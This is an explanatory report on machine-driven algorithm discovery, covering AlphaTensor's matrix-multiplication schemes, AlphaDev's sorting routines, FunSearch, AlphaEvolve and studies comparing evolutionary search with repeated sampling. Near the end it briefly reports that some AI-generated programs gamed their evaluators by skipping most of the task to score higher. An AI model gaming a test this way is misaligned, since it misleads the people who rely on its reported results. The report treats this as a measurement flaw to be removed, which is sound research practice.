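David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that no search procedure is best on all problems. Their *no-free-lunch theorems* apply to procedures that learn about a candidate only by testing it. All such procedures do equally well after the same number of distinct tests when their results are averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates.

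An example with three candidates, each scoring 0 or 1, shows why. There are eight possible score tables, and any procedure that tests two different candidates finds at least one 1 in exactly six of them, whichever two it picks and even if the first result guides the second choice. Across all eight tables, the scores of the tested candidates carry no information about the score of an untested one.

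Real problems are not a uniform sample of all possible ones. Similar packing rules often get similar scores, and a search that starts from good rules can exploit this. The theorems therefore allow a method to do better on the problems people actually have, but only by exploiting some regularity in those problems. A designer makes assumptions about these regularities when choosing the candidates, the changes to try and the training instances.

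These assumptions can fail if the training instances are too few or too easy. In the ParamILS experiments, a tuner that evaluated each setting with a single run picked one that was worse than the default on new formulas. Hutter and colleagues also tuned CPLEX, a commercial optimization program, with a limit of 300 seconds per run. The new setting did well on unseen instances under that limit, but its advantage disappeared when they allowed an hour. Testing on unseen instances alone would not have revealed this problem, because it came from the time limit.

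For Lion, the gap between search and use was much larger. Each trial in the search took at most 20 minutes on one chip, while the intended training runs could be more than 10,000 times larger. Chen and colleagues found that scores on the small tasks kept rising after performance on larger ones had begun to fall. In one search, the fall began only 15% of the way through. They therefore tested promising programs on a task ten times larger, and only those that beat the baseline there moved on to one a hundred times larger. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimizers, likewise argues that automatically discovered ones need especially careful testing across model sizes.

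### What training instances can guarantee

Gupta and Roughgarden (2015), in *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection*, treat the choice of an algorithm as a problem in statistical learning. This makes it possible to calculate how many training instances are enough. If every cost lies between 0 and H, a sufficient number is

$$m \ge C\left(\frac{H}{\varepsilon}\right)^2\left(d + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

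where C is a constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average training cost of every algorithm in the family is then within ε of its expected cost on new instances. The algorithm with the lowest training cost is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best in the family. The number d, called the pseudo-dimension, measures how flexible the family is. A more flexible family can fit accidents of the sample more easily, so it needs more instances.

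Maria-Florina Balcan and her colleagues extended this approach to many algorithms with continuous parameters. A finite number of instances can be enough even though there are infinitely many settings, because often only a limited number of settings behave differently. For any one list, the threshold rule above produces the same packing over whole ranges of t, so its cost is constant except at a finite number of jumps. Balcan and her colleagues showed how to bound d when costs have this piecewise structure. For a single parameter with constant pieces, d grows only with the logarithm of the number of pieces.

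These guarantees can be very loose. Applying a standard bound for finite families to SPEAR, with its 8 × 10¹⁷ settings, 302 training formulas and a 300-second limit, gives an error of up to 82 seconds at 95% confidence. For one setting chosen in advance and tested on 302 new formulas, a similar calculation gives 23 seconds. The actual test was far more encouraging, with the tuned solver finishing every formula in under 20 seconds. Both calculations also assume that new instances come independently from the same distribution as the old ones, so neither guarantee applies if, for example, next month's customers send a different mix of items.

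### What people fix before the search starts

A run cannot produce anything better than the best candidate in its search space, though more computation can bring the result closer to that limit.

| System | What people chose | What the search chose | Example of what was out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATzilla | Seven solvers, 48 features, training formulas | Which solver to run on each formula | A faster solver that was not among the seven |
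| Tuned SPEAR | The solver's code, 26 parameters and their allowed values | One value for each parameter | A heuristic that nobody had programmed |
| AutoML-Zero | 65 operations, three functions, one example at a time | The instructions in each function | Batch normalization, which uses several examples together |
| Lion | 45 functions, AdamW as the start, inputs and outputs | The steps that turn gradients into weight changes | A rule that stores more running averages than AdamW |

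The best algorithm in a search space can still be far better than anything people have found, especially when the space contains trillions of combinations. But small choices about how to define the space can exclude an important discovery. Chen and colleagues point out that some earlier searches for optimizers could not have found Lion because they did not allow changes to how the running average of gradients works.

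The program behind Lion still contained unnecessary steps after automatic clean-up, and the researchers removed these, merged two running averages into one and simplified the rest. Real and colleagues had to inspect evolved programs by hand to find which numbers they could safely tune for a new task.

People can improve the best result a tuner can reach by giving it more options to search between runs. After the first tuning results, SPEAR's developer turned more and more fixed choices into parameters and added new features for the tuner to try. He had considered removing one technique because it did not consistently help, but it proved useful once the tuner found good settings for it.

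Hutter and colleagues also used one version of ParamILS to tune another. Average performance improved in four of five test scenarios, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The tuning could change only four numbers in the second version, such as how often it restarts at random, so repeating the process could not have produced a new search method.

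## Finding algorithms by reinforcement learning

Genetic programming makes random changes and does not learn to choose better ones. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns to prefer the actions that lead to higher rewards, so the search improves with practice. Researchers apply it to algorithm design by turning the task into a single-player game. The state of the game is a partly built algorithm, each move adds a step, and the reward depends on whether the finished algorithm is correct and how efficiently it runs. Google DeepMind based two such systems, AlphaTensor and AlphaDev, on AlphaZero, its program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself.

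### Seven multiplications instead of eight

AlphaTensor looks for ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The textbook method for two 2 × 2 matrices A and B computes each entry of the result C as a sum of two products, such as c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁. With four entries, that makes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs seven, which Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write as

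$$
\begin{aligned}
m_1 &= a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22}) & m_2 &= (a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22}\\
m_3 &= (a_{21}+a_{22})\,b_{11} & m_4 &= (a_{12}-a_{22})(b_{21}+b_{22})\\
m_5 &= (a_{11}+a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22}) & m_6 &= a_{22}(b_{21}-b_{11})\\
m_7 &= (a_{21}-a_{11})(b_{11}+b_{12})
\end{aligned}
$$

$$
\begin{aligned}
c_{11} &= m_5+m_4-m_2+m_6 & c_{12} &= m_1+m_2\\
c_{21} &= m_3+m_6 & c_{22} &= m_5+m_7+m_1-m_3
\end{aligned}
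$$

For example, m₁ + m₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The two middle terms cancel and leave the correct value of c₁₂.

The method uses 18 additions and subtractions instead of the textbook's four additions, which is too many to justify saving one multiplication of single numbers. But Strassen's formulas also work when the entries are the four blocks of a larger matrix, and each of the seven block products can use the same formulas again. Adding large blocks takes far fewer operations than multiplying them, so the saved multiplication outweighs the extra additions. Each doubling of the side length n multiplies the number of multiplications by 7 instead of 8, which gives a total of n to the power log₂ 7, or about n^2.807. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) restates the general rule that a recursive scheme that multiplies k × k matrices with r multiplications gives an exponent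 of log r / log k.

Strassen's method, applied at two levels, multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. A scheme with 48 would lower the exponent to log 48 / log 4, or about 2.792. The saving is only 2%, but it recurs at every level of the recursion.

| Scheme | Exponent | Multiplications for 1,024 × 1,024 matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook, 8 for 2 × 2 | 3 | 1,074 million |
| Strassen, 7 for 2 × 2 | 2.807 | 282 million |
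| 48 for 4 × 4 | 2.792 | 255 million |
| 47 for 4 × 4, in two-element arithmetic only | 2.777 | 229 million |

### The count as a tensor's rank

A *tensor* here is a three-dimensional grid of numbers. The tensor for 2 × 2 multiplication has 4 × 4 × 4 positions, one for each choice of an entry from A, an entry from B and an entry from C. A position contains a 1 if the product of the entries from A and B is one of the terms added to form the entry of C, and a 0 otherwise. There are eight 1s, one for each multiplication in the textbook method.

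Each of Strassen's multiplications takes a weighted sum of entries of A, multiplies it by a weighted sum of entries of B, and adds the result to some entries of C, again with weights. The three lists of weights, u, v and w, define a *rank-one* tensor, whose value at position (i, j, k) is uᵢvⱼwₖ. A scheme with R multiplications is correct exactly when its rank-one tensors add up to the multiplication tensor T:

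$$T = \sum_{r=1}^{R} u^{(r)} \otimes v^{(r)} \otimes w^{(r)}$$

The *rank* of T is the smallest R for which this is possible. For 2 × 2 matrices the rank is 7, so no algorithm can use fewer multiplications than Strassen's. For 3 × 3 matrices the rank is still unknown.

### How AlphaTensor plays

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turns this equation into a game. The game starts with the multiplication tensor T. On each move, the player picks u, v and w, and their rank-one tensor is subtracted from what remains. The player wins by reaching a tensor of zeros, because the subtracted tensors then add up to T and form a correct algorithm. The player loses one point per move, and loses further points for running out of moves, based on how much of the tensor is left.

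The textbook method removes one of the eight 1s per move and scores −8. Strassen's method scores −7, but its moves look worse at first. Its product m₁, which contributes to c₁₂ and c₂₂, removes one of the 1s but creates three new nonzero values, so the player has ten positions to clear instead of eight. A player who always cleared as many positions as possible would avoid this move.

AlphaTensor therefore has to evaluate positions by where they lead. Its neural network takes in the remaining tensor, suggests moves and predicts the final score. Before each move, the program uses these outputs to explore many possible continuations. It trains the network on the games it has finished. For most sizes of interest, each position has more than a trillion possible moves, so the program considers only a sample.

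Splitting a tensor into few rank-one terms is hard, but adding terms to form a tensor is easy, so Fawzi and colleagues generated five million sets of random terms, summed each set, and trained the network to recover the terms from the sum. They also had the program play from about 100,000 equivalent versions of the starting tensor, since a solution to any of them converts into a solution to the original. Training used 1,600 game-playing processes and took a week.

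### From 49 to 48

AlphaTensor found a 47-multiplication scheme for 4 × 4 matrices in the *two-element field*, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. The scheme does not work in ordinary arithmetic because some of its terms cancel only in that field. For ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor only matched Strassen's 49 multiplications at this size, though it found more than 14,000 essentially different ways to do so. It did better on some rectangular matrices, reducing the count from 80 to 76 for a 4 × 5 matrix times a 5 × 5 one.

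In 2025, AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models revise programs, reduced the count to 48 multiplications. Its scheme used complex numbers, which include the square root of −1, even for matrices of real numbers. Dumas and colleagues then found an equivalent scheme with only rational coefficients, though they note that others had already announced a similar result. They used the symmetries of the multiplication tensor, which turn one correct scheme into another with the same number of multiplications. The University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*, part of an online catalogue of such schemes, still lists 48 as the best known count.

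Reinforcement learning also lost its lead in the two-element field. Medley, Gokul and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over $\mathbb{F}_2$*, describe a simpler method that soon beat AlphaTensor's 5 × 5 record. It starts from any correct scheme and makes random changes that keep it correct. Suppose two multiplications share the same sum P of entries of A, and the scheme adds P·Q to the output R and P·Q′ to the output R′. It can instead add P·Q to both outputs and P·(Q′ − Q) to R′. Occasionally a factor becomes zero, which removes a multiplication. Medley and colleagues' version makes over a billion such changes a second on one chip and needs no training. It reduced the record for 7 × 7 matrices in the two-element field from 248 multiplications to 245. This gives an exponent of about 2.827, so Strassen's method is still better for very large matrices.

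### Shorter methods that do not count

Some older methods for 4 × 4 matrices use 48 multiplications or fewer, as cp4space (2022) points out for one by Shmuel Winograd. It relies on the identity

$$(a_1 + b_2)(a_2 + b_1) = a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2 + a_1 a_2 + b_1 b_2$$

One multiplication on the left yields two of the products in an entry of C, plus two unwanted terms, a₁a₂ and b₁b₂. The first depends only on a row of A and the second only on a column of B, so the method computes each once and reuses it. A 4 × 4 product then takes 48 multiplications: 32 for the sixteen entries, 8 for the rows and 8 for the columns. Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46 in 1970.

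Multiplying out the left side gives b₂a₂, which the identity replaces with a₂b₂. These products are equal for numbers but usually differ when the entries are blocks of a larger matrix. The method therefore works only once, on single numbers, and saves nothing at further levels. Strassen's formulas, like every scheme that comes from a tensor decomposition, always keep the factor from A on the left, so they remain correct for blocks.

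### The best possible exponent

The schemes from AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve never held the record for the exponent. By 2024, mathematicians had lowered the record to about 2.371 with constructions that, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication*, are of purely theoretical interest. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) lowered it slightly further. In October 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model proved that the exponent for complex numbers is at most 9/4, or 2.25.

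Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, gave a simpler proof that covers every field, and formalized it in Lean. The proof begins with multiplying two polynomials with *a* coefficients each. The product has 2*a* − 1 coefficients, and computing it asymptotically takes about that many multiplications of numbers. Doğan and colleagues define a measure of how much matrix multiplication one can extract from this operation. They show that this measure is at least *a*^(4/3) and at most (2*a* − 1)^(3/ω), where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication. Both bounds can hold for very large *a* only if 4/3 ≤ 3/ω, so ω ≤ 9/4.

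In November, an OpenAI model proved that no algorithm can do better. Its bound, quoted in Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), is that multiplying n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. For 4 × 4 matrices, however, the bound requires only 12, so it does not rule out a scheme with 47.

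### AlphaDev's sorting routines

Programs sort so often that even a small speedup is useful. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, had AlphaDev write routines for sorting a few numbers in assembly language, whose instructions correspond closely to the steps a processor performs. AlphaDev writes each routine by playing a game in which each move adds one instruction. The state of the game is the program so far and the contents of the processor's registers and memory. The reward depends on how many test inputs the program sorts correctly and on its length or measured running time.

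AlphaDev found a program that sorts three numbers in 17 instructions, where the best human program took 18. For five numbers it needed 42 instead of 46, and for four it tied at 28. The saving for three numbers came near the end of the program, where the human version computes the minimum of A, B and C. An earlier step has already ensured that B ≤ C, so AlphaDev's version computes only the minimum of A and B.

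The researchers translated the routines for sorting three, four and five numbers into C++ and submitted them to LLVM's libc++, an open-source version of the C++ standard library, whose maintainers accepted them. The new code was up to 70% faster on lists of five elements and about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000, where the short routines do only part of the sorting. Much of the 70% probably came from removing the old code's conditional jumps, since saving an instruction or two would not produce a gain that large. Conditional jumps slow a processor down when it wrongly predicts which way the program will go.

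### A learned rule for learning

AlphaTensor and AlphaDev both learned with a reinforcement-learning rule that people had designed. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, built a system, DiscoRL, to find such a rule automatically. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, had earlier learned one from very simple environments. DiscoRL used a large number of complex ones, and works as follows:

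1. Many agents play video games. Each agent's network chooses actions and also makes predictions, some of which have no meaning fixed in advance.
2. A second network, the *meta-network*, reads an agent's recent outputs and rewards and sets targets for its actions and predictions.
3. The agent adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to the targets. The meta-network therefore serves as the learning rule.
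4. After several such updates, the system calculates how a change to the meta-network would have affected the agents' rewards, and adjusts it to raise them.

The rule learned from 57 Atari games, Disco57, scored 13.86 on those games, higher than any hand-designed rule. The score is an average that leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the level of a human player. Disco57 also worked well on benchmarks the search had not used, including ProcGen, whose levels a program generates. These results are more convincing than the Atari score because the search had used the Atari games. A second rule, Disco103, learned from 103 environments and did better still.

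DiscoRL's rule is a neural network, so people have to work out what it does from experiments, whereas Lion, the optimizer from the previous section, fits into three readable lines. Oh and colleagues found that the rule's predictions signal upcoming large rewards and changes in how varied the agent's choices will be. DiscoRL is not recursive self-improvement, because a fixed, human-designed procedure trained the meta-network, and the finished rule was not used to search for its successor.

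### Exact checks and human choices

AlphaTensor could play for a week without anyone judging its games because reaching a tensor of zeros proves that an algorithm is correct. A short program can check a finished 4 × 4 scheme by adding up its terms and comparing the 4,096 resulting numbers with the entries of the matrix multiplication tensor. A scheme that passes will not fail on untested matrices, so a search cannot raise its score with a wrong answer unless the checking program has a bug.

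Short sorting routines also allow a complete check. If a routine only compares and moves values, its behaviour depends only on their relative order. Five values can come in 541 orders, counting ties, so testing one example of each proves a five-value routine correct for all inputs. DiscoRL had no such check, because a game's score measures exactly how well a rule did in that game but does not guarantee how it will do in the next.

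For AlphaTensor, the proof covers the result and the number of multiplications, but not speed. If additions are counted too, the most efficient 48-multiplication scheme in the Lille catalogue takes about 7.4n^2.792 operations, while a well-known variant of Strassen's method takes 6n^2.807. On these figures, the newer scheme needs fewer operations only for matrices with more than about a million rows. To find algorithms that were fast in practice, Fawzi and colleagues added the measured running time on a particular chip to the reward. AlphaTensor then found faster algorithms, but those tuned for one type of chip did less well on another.

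People had also turned matrix multiplication into a game. They knew that a multiplication scheme is a tensor decomposition, set the penalty for each move, and decided which weights a move could use. For ordinary arithmetic, Fawzi and colleagues allowed only whole-number weights from −2 to 2, and acknowledged that this might exclude efficient algorithms. The rational 48-multiplication scheme contains fractions such as 1/8, so AlphaTensor could not have found it in that form.

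Some results also needed human work afterwards. For a few small sizes, AlphaTensor found schemes with few multiplications for multiplying a vector by a matrix whose entries on opposite sides of the diagonal are negatives of each other. Fawzi and colleagues noticed a pattern in these schemes, extended it to every size and proved that it works. For large matrices, the resulting method uses about half as many multiplications as the previous one.

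Someone also has to recognize which correct results matter. According to Infobae, OpenAI's November paper contained a second result that the company had not noticed but that outside researchers spotted in the abstract. The result showed that when Boolean circuits, which are built from simple logic gates, check whether all the items in a list are different, the number of steps they need grows faster than the length of the list. Computer scientists had sought a bound of this kind since the early 1970s.

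## Language models that write and revise candidate algorithms

AlphaTensor and AlphaDev could each play only the game people had designed for it. A language model can already write programs for many kinds of problem, so a search that uses one needs little more than a starting program and an evaluator. The model proposes changes to earlier candidates, the evaluator scores the results, and good candidates go into later prompts. AlphaEvolve used this method to find the 48-multiplication scheme for 4 × 4 matrices.

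### FunSearch and cap sets

FunSearch made the method widely known in 2023. Its user writes a program skeleton that stays fixed, and the language model rewrites one function inside it. For bin packing, that function set each bin's priority.

FunSearch's best-known result is in pure mathematics. A *cap set* is a collection of strings of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different strings add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For n = 2, the largest cap sets have four strings, such as 00, 01, 10 and 11. For larger n, there are far too many collections to try them all. FunSearch's skeleton went through the strings in order of priority and kept each one that still formed a cap set with those it had already kept, so the evolved function only had to supply a good order. For n = 8, this produced a cap set of 512 strings, 16 more than the previous record.

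Peran and colleagues point out that only 4 of 140 runs found a cap set of that size. A short program can verify the cap set, but a single run had only about a 3% chance of finding it. Each search also needed many samples from the model. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, reports that one instance of a related problem took two million programs and cost $800 to $1,400 in cloud computing.

### AlphaEvolve's loop

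*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to FunSearch that can revise a whole file. The user supplies a program that runs, even if it is crude, and an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. Special comments mark the start and end of each block that AlphaEvolve may change. The code outside these blocks stays fixed and serves the same role as FunSearch's skeleton.

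The system then repeats six steps, shown here with the two bin-packing lists from the start of the report.

1. *Sample.* The system draws a parent program from its database, along with a few other programs to serve as inspiration. Suppose the parent is best fit, which gives each bin the priority −g, where g is the gap that the item would leave there.
2. *Build the prompt.* The prompt contains these programs, their scores and instructions for proposing a change. The user can add background such as equations or research papers. The model can also suggest instructions of its own, which evolve in a separate database.
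3. *Generate an edit.* The model returns a piece of the parent's code and the text that should replace it. It might replace "−g" with "2 − g if g is at most 0.05, otherwise g".
4. *Apply the edit.* This creates the child program, which is the earlier threshold rule with t = 0.05: the tightest bin for very close fits, otherwise the roomiest.
5. *Evaluate.* The evaluator runs the child. On the two lists it uses four bins in total, while first fit and best fit each use five.
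6. *Store.* The child goes into the database with its scores, and later rounds can draw it as a parent.

The edit in this small example adds a condition, a threshold and two suitable formulas at once, which a random mutation would rarely do. A real evaluator would use many more lists.

AlphaEvolve runs many of these rounds in parallel. In the 2025 experiments, it used Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate many proposals quickly and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro to generate occasional better ones.

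*Staged evaluation* saves computation on bad candidates. Each new program first runs on a small or easy test, and only programs that do well enough go on to harder ones. For example, a packing rule might have to do well on ten short lists before the evaluator runs it on thousands of long ones. An early stage may therefore discard a rule that is mediocre on short lists but excellent on long ones. AlphaEvolve needs relatively few candidates, so its users can devote around 100 hours of computing time to evaluating a single one.

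A search that always revises the current best program can get stuck on minor variations of it. AlphaEvolve's database therefore uses ideas from two older methods. The first divides programs into *islands*, populations that evolve independently, so that a program that does well early cannot take over all of them. FunSearch also used islands, and periodically cleared the weakest ones and restarted them with programs from the others. The second method, *MAP-elites*, sorts programs by features other than their score and keeps the best program in each category. If packing rules were sorted by code length and speed, the best short, fast rule would stay in the database even when longer rules packed better, and later programs could still use its idea.

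Novikov and colleagues compare typical uses of the two systems as follows.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One Python function of 10 to 20 lines | A file of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Evaluating one candidate | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on specialized chips |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Effect of a stronger model | No benefit | Better results |
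| Context in the prompt | Earlier programs only | Also background and feedback |
| Scores | One | One or several |

### Results on mathematical problems

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems where the goal is to find an object with some extreme property, such as a dense packing. It matched the best known object in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Many of the objects it matched were probably already optimal.

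For many of these problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that searched for the object, rather than the object itself. Each program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. Early programs made large gains from a crude start, and later ones specialized in fine adjustments. Several programs in succession could produce the final object, and none of them would necessarily be useful for another problem.

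The improvements vary greatly in size. AlphaEvolve reduced the side length of a hexagon that holds a fixed number of smaller ones from 4 to 3.942. In 11 dimensions, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record for this *kissing number*. It lowered a bound in a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős from 0.380926 to 0.380924. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems on which it found something new and advised on how to formulate them.

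Novikov and colleagues removed components of AlphaEvolve one at a time to find out which mattered, testing each version three times on matrix multiplication and kissing numbers. On both tasks, results got worse without background information in the prompt, and without evolution, when the model was given the same initial program every time. Results on matrix multiplication also got worse when the researchers used only a small model, stopped the prompts from evolving, or let AlphaEvolve change just one part of the program. These results suggest that each component helped on the tasks chosen, but both tasks may favour evolution because they reward long chains of improvements. One of the matrix multiplication programs took 15 successive changes.

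### Use at Google and elsewhere

Google's data centres face a version of bin packing in which every job needs both processor time and memory. If a machine runs out of one, whatever remains of the other is stranded. AlphaEvolve started from the rule that Google was already using to rank machines for each job and arrived at this score:

$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. The sum of the two fractions is smallest, at 2, when c and m are equal, so the rule favours machines on which the job would take the same share of both resources.

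For a job that needs 2 processor cores and 4 GB of memory, a machine with 4 cores and 8 GB free scores −3, since c and m are both 0.5. A machine with 4 cores and 32 GB free scores −4.875, although it has more free memory. Two such jobs would fill the first machine exactly, but on the second they would leave 24 GB unusable because no cores would be free.

AlphaEvolve evaluated candidate rules in a simulator that replayed past workloads, and the researchers then tested the best one on recent workloads that the search had not used. Google now runs this rule throughout its data centres, where by the company's own measurements it recovers 0.7% of total computing capacity on average. The rule only ranks machines that other software has found suitable, so a mistake in it could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine that cannot run it. Google chose it over a solution from deep reinforcement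 learning because it performed better and engineers could read and debug it.

Google also reported a 32% speed-up of a routine that many language models rely on, and faster training of the Gemini models that AlphaEvolve itself uses. Human experts confirmed that the faster routine was correct for all inputs. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's chips, but this mattered less because software used later in the design process found the same saving independently.

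Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an impact report from May, lists many more applications. It reports that AlphaEvolve reduced the amount of data that Google's Spanner database writes for each request by 20%, and cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. Among outside customers, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models, and FM Logistic used it to improve its delivery routes by 10.4%. These are company figures, and the report does not explain how the companies measured them. In July, Beyer (2026) announced in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* that all Google Cloud customers could use the system, after a private preview that began in December 2025.

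### Variants of the loop

Several research groups have changed what the database stores or how the system chooses its next proposal. Evolution of Heuristics (2024) stores a short description of the idea behind each program and has the model revise the idea and the code together. For a packing rule, the idea might be "avoid gaps too small for any later item". According to Peran and colleagues, Evolution of Heuristics found better packing rules than FunSearch with far fewer calls to the model. But it used a different model from FunSearch, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of storing ideas.

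ShinkaEvolve, from Sakana AI, aims to need fewer samples. It adapts how it picks parent programs, rejects proposals that are too similar to existing programs, and makes more use of the language models that have recently produced useful edits. One of its test problems is to fit 26 circles into a square of side 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve matched AlphaEvolve's result on this problem in 150 rounds, at a cost of about $12.

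Part of this efficiency came from the prompt, which gave the best known total and advised the model on where to put large and small circles and which optimization software to use. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, ran ShinkaEvolve three times with this prompt and three times with one that gave little more than the problem. ShinkaEvolve reached the published result in all three runs with the hints but in only one of the three without them.

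*SEAEVO* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes SeaEvo, an addition to existing systems that keeps track of strategies. Programs with very different code can rely on the same idea, so a database that holds only code and scores may make a search look more varied than it is. SeaEvo stores a written strategy with each program and sorts the strategies into five groups by meaning. Each prompt includes one strategy from the parent program's group and one from another group, chosen where possible from programs that succeed on cases where the parent fails. Every ten rounds, the model lists which approaches are working, which have stopped improving and which remain little explored.

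Adding SeaEvo raised ShinkaEvolve's average on the circle problem from 2.520 to 2.630 over three runs. On four tasks from computer systems, the average gain was 32%, but this depends heavily on one run on Prism, a task about allocating language models to chips. That run scored 78, while the other two averaged about 26, as did ShinkaEvolve alone. Without the outlier, the average gain over the four tasks falls to about 16%. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three other methods 40 times each on Prism, filtered out invalid programs, and got no score above 26.8. The program that scored 78 therefore needs an independent check before it counts as a better algorithm.

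### Does it help to state hypotheses?

Smith's system, The Little Scientist, makes a language-model agent follow the scientific method. Before changing the code, the agent must write down a hypothesis and predict the score. Afterwards, it must explain any difference between the predicted and actual scores. When progress stalls, a second agent proposes a different way of looking at the problem.

Smith applied the system to finding motifs, short DNA patterns that mark where certain proteins bind. After about 2,150 agent runs, the system had produced an algorithm that ran 11 times as fast as STREME, a widely used tool. On 132 datasets, the algorithm scored 0.842 and STREME scored 0.803, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

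Smith then ran a preregistered experiment to test whether the hypotheses had contributed to this success. Smith ran ten versions of the system, most with some part of the method removed, ten times each, and each run could evaluate up to 15 programs. As a control, Smith generated programs independently and calculated the expected score of the best of 15.

| Method | Average score on the 15 search datasets | Best program's score on 53 other datasets |
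|---|---|---|
| Full scientific method | 0.794 | 0.877 |
| Best of 15 independent programs | 0.846 | 0.876 |
| Minimal prompt with the last attempt | 0.890 | 0.874 |

The full method did worse than independent sampling on the search datasets and used seven to eight times as many *tokens*, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In the versions that made predictions, only 32% to 61% of scores fell within the range the agent had predicted. Smith had registered the expectation that removing parts of the method would not improve it, and therefore treats the opposite result as exploratory.

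The minimal prompt, which contained only the problem, the evaluation interface, a baseline and the last attempt, clearly beat independent sampling on the search datasets, but this lead disappeared on the held-out data. In one run of another version, the held-out score rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699 while the search score kept rising. The experiment covers only one problem and one model, GLM-4.7, so explicit hypotheses might still help with other problems or models.

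### Evolution against repeated sampling

Smith's control is a form of *repeated sampling*, in which a system asks a model for many programs from the same prompt and keeps the best. It uses the same evaluator as an evolutionary search but never revises a program, so comparing the two shows how much revision adds. Developers often skip this comparison. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026), a study of what evolutionary searches pass from one program to the next, cites an audit of 27 self-evolving systems for recommendation and ranking, none of which included a comparison with a random search on the same budget.

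Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, giving each method a budget of $20 per problem. One simple method, repeated sampling, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, whatever their scores, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. The researchers also compared the methods on ten tasks that asked for heuristics for hard optimization problems. Each method wrote 50 programs, and both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the tasks.

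These results suggest that ShinkaEvolve's extra components add little at modest budgets, but the researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run for each mathematical problem. For the kissing number in 11 dimensions, the two simple methods both reached 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve reached 402, all far below the earlier record of 592. AlphaEvolve, probably with a much larger budget, had found 593.

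Comparing single runs can also rank methods incorrectly. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved and colleagues ran three evolutionary methods 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 rounds per run. On one task, planning how to send data between cloud regions, EvoX ranked last when they compared one run of each method and first when they compared the best of 40. More rounds did not always help. On Prism, EvoX did best with 32 runs of 60 rounds each.

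Even a comparison with equal numbers of programs can be unfair, because an evolutionary prompt contains the program to revise and often several others, so each proposal uses more tokens than a fresh sample. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, reexamined these runs and found that one evolutionary proposal used about as many tokens as six independent samples. They compared the methods' best results at equal token counts. The ranges below cover the three evolutionary methods.

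| Task | Evolution's lead, equal number of programs | Evolution's lead, equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 31% to 33% | 23% to 28% |
| Sending data between cloud regions | 2% to 6% | −1% to 5% |
| Circle packing | 2% to 4% | 1% to 4% |
| Scheduling database transactions | 3% to 4% | 2% to 4% |
| Prism | 0% | 0% |

The table leaves out programs that the researchers found had scored higher by skipping most of the task. One of these had made evolution look five times better than sampling at scheduling transactions.

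The Heilbronn problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. On this task, revising a good program kept producing better ones, while on the other four, starting from scratch worked almost as well. One way to describe the difference is with a *search landscape*, in which similar programs lie close together and height represents score. Evolution has an advantage when a long path of small changes leads uphill, but it can add little when independent attempts already land near the top.

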